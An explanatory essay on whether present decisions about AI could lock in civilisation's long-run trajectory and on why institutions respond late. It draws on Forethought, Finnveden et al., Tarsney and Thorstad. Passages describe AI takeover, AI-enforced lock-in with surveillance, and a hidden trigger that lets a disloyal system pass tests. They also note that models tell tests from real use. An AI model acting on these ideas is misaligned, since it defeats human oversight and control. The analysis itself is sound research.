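# The long-run stakes of decisions about AI, and the harm done when institutions respond late

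## What is the argument, and which ideas does it rest on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or proving theorems. Many researchers, officials and heads of AI companies now argue that the choices people make about AI over a few years could affect civilisation for a very long time, and that the institutions responsible for those choices may act too late. This argument draws on older work by philosophers, who have long asked whether people today can predictably change the distant future, and by scholars of law and technology, who have asked why rules lag behind inventions.

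*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) probably comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. During that time, people would face what they call grand challenges: new weapons of mass destruction, a seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest AI, and the legal standing of digital minds. They describe these challenges as forks in the road and do not expect many of them to go well unless people prepare. They also think human institutions work far too slowly to handle them.

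That forecast is a strong one. The argument also has a weaker form, which does not depend on it:

1. Some decisions about AI that people make now will have very long-lasting effects.
2. Good outcomes are not the default. They depend on what people do.
3. Institutions tend to respond late.
4. Earlier action could avoid some of the harm that lateness causes.

*Conclusion:* preparation and earlier action are worth more than they seem.

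A government that expects to fix AI problems once they become obvious will put a low value on preparing for them. That value is too low if fixes usually come years after the problem is obvious, or when little can still change. This does not yet show what form the preparation should take. It could be a law, a research programme, or a team of civil servants who understand the technology.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Harm that follows a late response may have been unavoidable, because nobody knew enough earlier or because an early rule would have been a bad one. One objection specific to AI is that people could leave the hard problems to future systems much cleverer than they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some problems will arrive before any such system that people can trust, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then.

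### What survives without the first premise

Premise 1 is the most contested of the four, and a reader can reject it and keep the rest. Take an invented case, purely as an illustration. A problem kills 1,000 people a year until an effective measure arrives, and the measure arrives twelve years after the first warning. Cutting the twelve years to nine saves 3,000 lives, whatever one thinks about the year 3000. In symbols, the benefit of acting *d* years sooner is

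*h* × *d* + *p* × *V*

where *h* is the yearly harm, *p* is the chance that the extra delay would let some bad arrangement become permanent, and *V* is the value that would then be lost. Someone who rejects premise 1 sets *p* to zero and still has the first term. Someone who accepts it may find that the second term swamps the first even when *p* is tiny, because *V* could be enormous.

This swamping is a political weakness as well as a philosophical one. Longtermism is the view that puts particular weight on how humanity's distant future goes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation.

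Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is roughly 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley count each of these events as killing at least five billion people. They therefore put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

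These inputs are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases. Part of the AI figure may not belong in the sum, because an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense destroys humanity's long-term potential but need not kill five billion people. On the other hand, Ord assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, which looks low in late 2026. Shulman and Thornley's case holds even if the inputs are quite wrong in either direction, because many of the measures they favour are worth their cost as long as the risks exceed some low value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* cites their work for the same point, that one can worry about the largest risks from AI without being a longtermist.

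### What counts as a decision about AI

Developers make the most visible decisions when they choose what to train and what to release. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with extra safeguards.

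Governments decide whether a company may release a highly capable model without a written plan for managing its risks, and leaving the choice to companies is also a decision. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, mostly by choice, and Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

Other choices, such as where to build data centres, can look like ordinary industrial policy but determine who controls the strongest AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that no single party can use AI to take power.

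Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two countries that agree to build all their military and law-enforcement AI to uphold the treaty between them. Each country would need to be able to verify the other's systems, which would take a much better understanding of how AI models work inside.

### What AI can do in December 2026

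These choices have become pressing because AI systems have changed so quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest public models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Leading systems had already reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by February. Security analyses by AI companies, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that malicious actors and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with real cyberattacks. Testing models before release had also become less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In February Bengio and colleagues considered it possible that progress to 2030 would slow,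 continue at the recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself.

### How choices last: trajectory, path dependence, lock-in

Humanity's *long-run trajectory* is the broad course of civilisation over centuries or longer. It covers who holds power, which values guide civilisation, and how well people and other beings live. Changing it is like changing profession, which affects every later year of a person's career, whereas a broken leg costs them only a season's wages.

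Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns this picture into mathematics. Let *v*(*t*) be the value of humanity at time *t*, on whatever theory of value one holds, and let τ be the time at which humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve,

*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t*

which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. An action that changes the trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. A small change in height that lasts for the whole of τ can therefore outweigh a large change that lasts a decade. The method assumes that value is something one can add up and assign to dates, and it is silent on any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break.

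*Path dependence* means that a later outcome depends on an earlier event that could easily have gone differently. For example, the first few people to cross a new lawn pick a route more or less at random. They wear down the grass, others follow the worn track, and the council eventually paves it. Some political scientists reserve the term for self-reinforcing processes like this one, but premise 1 requires only the broader sense.

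The argument needs more than path dependence, though. Forethought sets three conditions for an effect to matter in the very long run: it could easily not have happened; it will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan; and it predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. The third is hard to meet because someone can be sure that a choice will have a permanent effect and still have no idea which option would have the better one.

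*Lock-in* is a moment after which the range of likely long-run outcomes is much narrower than before. A town that lays the foundations for a bridge at one of five possible sites, for instance, rules out the other four. This definition follows one in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought quotes their definition with approval and draws two consequences from it. First, things can still change after a lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but its rise could still have ruled out most other futures. Second, there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, because "much narrower" is a matter of degree. Whether AI could cause lock-in across a whole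 civilisation is a separate question, and the answer depends on particular mechanisms, such as institutions that AI systems enforce.

### How responses lag: institutions, inertia, the pacing problem

*Institutions*, by the economist Douglass North (1991), gives a standard definition of institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another, including customs and taboos as well as constitutions and laws. This definition is broad enough to include a bus queue. Premise 3 concerns a narrower group, the lasting bodies and sets of rules through which people make collective decisions. Examples include legislatures, regulators, courts, treaties, company boards and, on a small scale, a residents' association with a rulebook and an annual meeting.

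*Institutional inertia* is the tendency of institutions to keep to existing rules and routines after the reasons for them have changed, as when an office still requires faxed signatures. Munck af Rosenschöld, Rozema and Frye-Levine (2014), in *Institutional Inertia and Climate Change*, review research on why governments have been slow to cut emissions and call this quality "stickiness". They add that it is arguably a defining trait of institutions, since people rely on them for stability and predictability. Inertia is therefore not simply a fault, because people could not rely on a court that changed its rules every month.

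The *response lag* is the time from the first credible warning of a problem until a measure against it works in practice. Suppose parents report a dangerous crossing in March, the council votes for traffic lights the following March, and the lights come on that September. The lag is eighteen months. Counting only to the vote would give twelve months and leave out the six months after it, when the crossing was still as dangerous as before.

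A lag matters more when the problem keeps changing. This happens in the *pacing problem*, where technology changes faster than the law and the bodies that govern it. For example, a school bans phone calls in class, but by the time the rule is in the handbook, the pupils' phones have cameras. The term goes back to an Arizona State University project that led to the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) claims that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he says, outdated rules govern some problems and others have no meaningful oversight. One of his examples is American air-pollution law. Congress tied the duty to clean up ozone to a particular ozone standard,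 but the same statute required the regulator to revise that standard periodically, so enforcing the text as written would in time become absurd.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate an extreme case of the pacing problem by imagining the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would run the same course faster. But human thought and parliamentary calendars do not speed up with technology, so the people in charge would be like someone living through the real century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

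In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a problem that even a fast legislature would face, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, moving a kitchen sink is easy on the plan, but people learn where it should have gone only by cooking there, when the pipes are already in the wall.

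Writers on AI often treat the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma as the same idea. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), for example, cites Collingridge as a source for the pacing problem. The difference affects the remedy, because faster lawmaking would reduce the pacing problem but would do nothing about early ignorance of a technology's effects, and it could produce bad rules sooner. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI that closely resembles Collingridge's, in which officials may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. As Genus and Stirling point out, he listed ways to make it easier, including keeping several technical options open and preferring designs that people can correct after a mistake.

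## How could a decision about AI still matter thousands of years from now?

Collingridge had in mind technologies that become hard to change within a few decades, but Premise 1 of the argument needs effects that last for thousands of years or longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that human actions could have such effects. It examines why past governments failed to last and whether AGI would remove the causes.

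Some regimes end because outsiders invade, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Leaders also age and die, and their successors want other things. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and tried to erase the names of the others, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. New technologies can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. People inside the state also sometimes overthrow it, often with the help of the soldiers it relies on. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with AGI systems in place of human staff could avoid all of these threats, and could then pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

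This claim is about what rich and determined people could do once AGI exists. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about how likely anyone is to try.

### What it means for something to lock in

A lock-in sharply narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. Finnveden and colleagues define "likely" from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, which happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before some date, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

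Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in differently, as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. This description excludes a ruler who could rewrite the constitution at any time but never will. William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, regards such rulers as one of the central cases of lock-in. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* includes them, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to stop society from changing from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument.

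MacAskill's test requires path dependence, extreme persistence and a predictable change in the value of the future. He and Finnveden et al. describe mechanisms that nearly all concern persistence, and they give much less evidence that anyone can tell in advance which lasting outcome would be better.

### An AI-enforced constitution, step by step

Suppose that after AGI arrives, one country, company or alliance has no military rival, and its leaders want a particular constitution to hold indefinitely. According to Forethought, they could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give it the means to do so, and store copies of it in many places. They could also reload the original from time to time to check that later systems still have the same goals, much as American judges could ask James Madison what he meant if he were still alive.

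A written text preserves only part of what its writers thought. We can't find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they didn't write down enough. An institution's founders could train an AGI by discussing unusual cases with it at length, and it could then give a judgment on most new ones.

This assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goals they intend, which is the unsolved alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in needs only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to align a system far more intelligent than people. A dominant power could also ban rival AI, which would let it use slow, expensive alignment methods. The AGI's values need not match the founders' exactly, since one imperfect transfer to an AGI may preserve more of those values than a long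 series of human heirs would.

If developers fail at this step and deploy powerful AGI anyway, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary politics is to continue. Control by those systems could also last a very long time. Governments could avoid this outcome by agreeing not to build such systems.

The AGI could enforce the constitution by running the state directly, or developers could build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. Either way, the regime would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. The regime would also have to stop anyone from building disloyal systems, which would require surveillance.

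Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of surveillance in which one AI watches each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end chips with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, running an AI on eight chips for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade of such declines would reduce the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, and AGI would probably make the world richer as well.

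They doubt anything so extreme would be necessary. Controlling powerful weapons and stopping people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space might be enough. Their main worry here is computer security, because if one system controlled everything, a single hack could do worldwide damage. The step also fails if the power was never as dominant as it believed.

**Storing copies.** Computers occasionally corrupt data, and over a million years even rare errors add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each copy of some piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is

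3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. With five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. An earthquake could damage every copy in a data centre at once, so the copies have to be far apart. Global disasters are the remaining natural threat. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over a million years would be 63%. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be far sturdier than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, whereas AI systems could run on nuclear power.

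None of this protects against a deliberate attack on every copy, and perfect storage preserves the founders' mistakes along with everything else.

Checking successors against the original is probably the weakest step. Error correction can keep a file intact, but a system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. People's values seem to be a messy mix of habits and intuitions that experience can change. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of AGI.

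Finnveden and colleagues propose giving as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution would start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and brief it on the decision. It could also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and check whether they agree. Systems with less experience could supervise those with more, and the institution could regularly reset systems to a state it had already tested.

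This could go wrong in several ways. For example, if a constitution from 1900 protects the privacy of letters and someone wakes its guardian to rule on email, the guardian must first learn what computers and internet providers are, among other things. As it learns more in order to judge, it becomes more like the systems it is supposed to check.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system. Such a system could behave well until it saw the prime factors of one particular enormous number. It could easily verify those factors, but testers could not feasibly find them, so they could never run the test that would expose it. Testers already face a milder version of this problem because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Finnveden and colleagues hope that supervisors will be able to read a system's goals directly from its internal computations, but they are unsure how far that will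 be possible.

One reply to *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 forum post on long-term priorities, adds that fixed values may not be enough to make a lock-in last. If experience changes what an AGI means by "freedom" or "harm", its behaviour can change while its stated goals stay the same. The reply also points out that rational agents sometimes act at random, and that over a long enough time a chance action might end the lock-in.

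An institution that feared drift enough could ban philosophical inquiry, and then all technological progress, to keep new situations from arising. It might then be unable to leave Earth, and so last only until the ageing sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life, in one to two billion years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and resisting outsiders solid, but are less certain of those about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepts stagnation avoids most of the difficult cases. They still think it more likely than not that stability is possible for a trillion years, unless alien civilisations interfere. The argument about resisting outsiders relies on the strong assumption that a power already has uncontested dominance.

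### Other ways for power and values to last

Death has always limited how long any ruler's values can prevail. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but weaker effect.

How much weaker is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power for other reasons. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that cities, firms and nations can outlive any person and yet often change their values greatly, so a long life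 does not guarantee constant values.

Rulers who accept death could still design their successors. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents might one day choose some of their children's preferences too. A dictator who chose the population's preferences would need no secret police, because people would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, if moral views improve partly because each generation sees things afresh, parents who build their own morality into their descendants would end that source of improvement.

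People might also edit themselves. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party loyalist incapable of changing sides. Someone could also give themselves a wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that wish, which would make them unlikely to reverse the change. Such edits would matter in the long run mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

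Other mechanisms remove the kinds of surprises that have unseated rulers, such as new technology. At *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which people have made every major invention, no new machine could shift the balance of power. Well before that, better forecasting could help rulers avoid mistakes.

Competition also causes change, and it would weaken if one group gained most of the world's power. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Forethought expects that if AI advances speed up further AI progress, even a small lead would grow quickly and make the leading country or alliance far more powerful than all others. It also expects a world dictator to be worse than an average person with the same power, because people who seek such positions are more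 likely to be cruel or manipulative.

Hanson doubts the premise. He can easily imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals, and he is sceptical that any single AI project could pull so far ahead. He thinks a central authority strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in is itself a likely cause of one. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether natural selection would keep changing the outcome if several immortal institutions with conflicting values kept fighting. Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer. If AI systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, no set of values would have much of an advantage, and selection between values would mostly stop.

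A balance of power could also become permanent if defence became much easier than attack. Nuclear weapons favour the defender, although they are purely destructive, because even a much stronger country does not want to suffer a nuclear strike. Earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, did not last. Fixed borders would not amount to lock-in on their own, according to a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, because ideas can still cross them.

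In space, defenders might have a permanent advantage over attackers. An attacker would have to carry its forces across light years, in view of the defender, and would know the target's position only as it was years earlier. The defender could surround its star system with dust, which is devastating to anything that hits it at close to the speed of light, or could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defenders do have this advantage, the first division of star systems might never change by force. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was strongest at the start would keep nearly everything, and under an auction the richest would.

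Forethought thinks that large-scale space settlement could become possible soon after AI starts to speed up its own development. Competition for control of space could begin near Earth. A Forethought podcast discusses whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites.

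### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Nobody would need all of this technology at the start. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders can count on only ten years in power. They use the ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Extending their power in stages would also let rulers spread the cost over time and put off deciding exactly what to make permanent.

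The arithmetic depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. As an illustration, suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. The chance that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the product shrinks towards zero and they lose power eventually. "Eventually" can still be a very long time if the periods keep doubling in length:

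| Illustrative case | Still in power after about 10,000 years | After about 1.3 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods double, risk halves from 10% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Periods double, risk stays at 10% | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| Every period is ten years, risk stays at 10% | practically 0% | practically 0% | 0% |

Forethought gives the general condition. Let *h*(*t*) be the rate at which the leaders risk losing power at time *t*. The chance that they still hold it at time *t* is

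*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*s*) d*s*)

and this stays above zero for ever only if the total risk, added up over all future time, is finite. For that, *h*(*t*) has to fall faster than 1/*t*. The middle row of the table sits roughly on the boundary: the yearly risk falls about as fast as 1/*t*, which is not quite enough.

To last forever, a regime would need its risk of ending to keep shrinking toward zero. If a small risk remains, say 1 in 10,000 a year from causes that nobody has thought of, the regime will eventually end, but it will last 10,000 years on average. A low risk is much easier to believe in than one that keeps shrinking, and it is enough for a decision about AI to matter for thousands of years.

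It also follows that the decisive moment could come before the technology that makes power permanent. Forethought suggests that the writing of the American constitution might turn out to be an example. The founders' liberal values have lasted in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States built superintelligent AI first, and AI-enforced institutions then carried those values forward, the founders would have helped to shape the very distant future in a way they could hardly have foreseen.

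### How likely is it?

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he is estimating that events before 2100 will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be.

If the future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds today are even, a fall of a third in the variance would correspond to reaching odds of about 79 to 21 by 2100, in one direction or the other. That would be a large shift for one century but would leave most of the uncertainty in place. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

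MacAskill's estimate is a judgement. Nobody has data on how the value of civilisations varies, and he does not derive the figure from a model. He does give some of the probabilities behind it. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, which is also a judgement.

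It is easy to see why people might want to make beliefs or institutions permanent. Rulers have often tried to do this with their own beliefs. For example, the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning people could want some stability too. Finnveden and colleagues mention permanent bans on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and institutions that change only through voting or moral reflection. Some leaders might want stability in order to survive, because if AI compressed centuries of upheaval into a few years, they might need far more stable institutions to live out their own lives.

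### Are extinction and AI takeover special?

Some philosophers accept the fade-out objection, that the effects of present actions disappear over long periods, but make an exception for human extinction because it is irreversible. Forethought gives two reasons to think this exception is less clear-cut than it seems.

If humans went extinct but other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some species would evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, this part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacement civilisations were as good as a human one, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less to the very distant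 future than it first seems. This discount may be too large, because whatever killed every human might also leave the planet much less habitable. It also applies only to the distant future and doesn't reduce the loss to the people who died.

AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the distant future would not be empty. To say that a takeover would be bad in the long run is therefore to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that anyone who can make that judgment has no strong reason to refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. He accepts that human societies may resemble each other far more than they resemble anything AI systems might build, but he thinks that futures under human control could still differ enormously in value.

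*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which reducing the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future. In this case, terrorists could soon have weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without such a government is worth 100 if humanity survives, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so someone who cared only about preventing extinction would choose the worse option.

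That case depends heavily on its numbers. One reply to *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins with predictable long-run effects would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, not 5%. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes, and people who already work to prevent those would have little reason to change course. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* goes further, calling it extremely hard for any present action to have predictable effects on the world trillions of years from now.

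Preventing extinction also still has a practical advantage as a goal, as another reply to *Against Maxipok* points out. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values, or which way of making decisions, should last.

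## Would the effects of today's choices fade out anyway?

Most choices have little effect after a few generations. A Roman official who fixed the price of grain changed people's lives for some years, but bad harvests, other officials and invading armies then changed them again, until his decision no longer mattered. According to the fade-out objection, the same will happen to today's decisions about AI. Much of the disagreement is about the yearly rate at which later events erase the effects of a decision.

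### How long does a difference last?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model around that number. An action puts the world into some state, such as having a certain treaty, when it would otherwise have been in the opposite state. Every year there is a small chance of an event that makes the action irrelevant. If this rate, *r*, is constant, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the average number of years it lasts is

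∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*

| Yearly rate of erasure | Average duration | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% |

The effect of getting a treaty adopted can end in two ways. A later government may repeal the treaty, or countries might have signed it a few years later without the original effort. The yearly chances of these two events add together. For example, if the chance of repeal is 1% a year and the chance that the treaty would have come about anyway is 2% a year, the effect lasts 33 years on average, rather than the 100 years it would last if repeal were the only risk. Similarly, a government that passes an AI safety rule five years before events would have forced it to has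 made a five-year difference, even if the rule stays in force for much longer.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The money could go to public health in poor countries, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, or to reducing the risk that humanity goes extinct in the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

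If people never leave Earth and go on producing about six billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit of the second option is roughly

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) / *r*

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year. The difference between survival and extinction would then have to last more than 80 million years on average, which seems unlikely for a species on one planet.

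Tarsney's other version assumes that people start to settle other stars in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The break-even rate is then about 0.000135 a year, or an average duration of about 7,400 years. The benefit is sensitive to *r* because the civilisation gets bigger as well as lasting longer. The integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴, so over much of the range a tenfold fall in the rate makes the benefit about ten thousand times larger.

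These thresholds depend heavily on the deliberately pessimistic guess about what $1 million can do. If $1 million reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the Earth-bound threshold rises to 0.6% a year. An effect that lasts 170 years on average would then be enough.

Nobody knows the true rate, and this uncertainty makes long-lasting effects more likely than they would be at the average of the possible rates. Suppose, as an illustration, that *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A difference then has about a 45% chance of surviving a thousand years, because it would very probably survive if the lower rate is the true one. Using the average of the two rates would wrongly put that chance at 0.6%.

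Tarsney finds that a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, combined with a further 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one in a million or less, is enough for spending on preventing extinction to do at least 47 times as much expected good as spending on health. He therefore concludes that the case for prioritising the far future survives the fade-out objection, provided one is willing to maximise expected value. He is uneasy about that condition because, on some reasonable views, nearly all of the expected benefit comes from outcomes with a minuscule chance of happening.

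That result concerns extinction. Tarsney expects a higher rate of erasure for efforts to reform institutions or change values, because later people can more easily undo such changes, or make them themselves if the first attempt fails. Much of the argument about AI concerns such changes, but Tarsney does not estimate a rate for them.

### Shrinking effects and unpredictable ones

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that there are probably few decisions whose long-run effects outweigh everything that happens sooner. One reason is that the probability of a long-run effect may fall faster than its size grows. For example, if an action's long-run effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the probability of an effect worth more than fifty lives would be below one in a million.

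In support, Thorstad points to events that had surprisingly small lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam. This is good evidence that economies recover, but a city that regains its old population can still be permanently ten years behind where it would have been. As Thorstad acknowledges, the bombing also ended a war, and studies that compare districts cannot measure an effect on the whole world.

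Thorstad next argues that it is hard to tell whether an act's long-run effects will be good or bad. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into that founder's chief opponent, and with so little evidence, the two possibilities largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage must have changed the modern world a great deal, but even with hindsight it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad calls this cancelling "washing out", a term other writers use for fading. The two are different, because an effect can last for ever and still cancel out in expectation.

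A formula that Thorstad borrows from economics shows how weak evidence should shrink a forecast. Someone who starts with no idea whether an action helps or harms should multiply any forecast of its effect by

*D* = 1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

If the noise has 99 times the variance of the true effects, *D* is 1/100, and a forecast of a thousand lives saved should count as ten. There is little evidence on how noisy forecasts over centuries are. Thorstad found only a few studies of forecasts over even 20 or 30 years, with mixed results, and none over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell toward chance as the horizon approached five years, but stayed above it.

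People can also miss a good option because nobody has thought of it. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness would improve the world's long-run future, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find them. The donor therefore has to choose between half a dozen charities by how much blindness each prevents.

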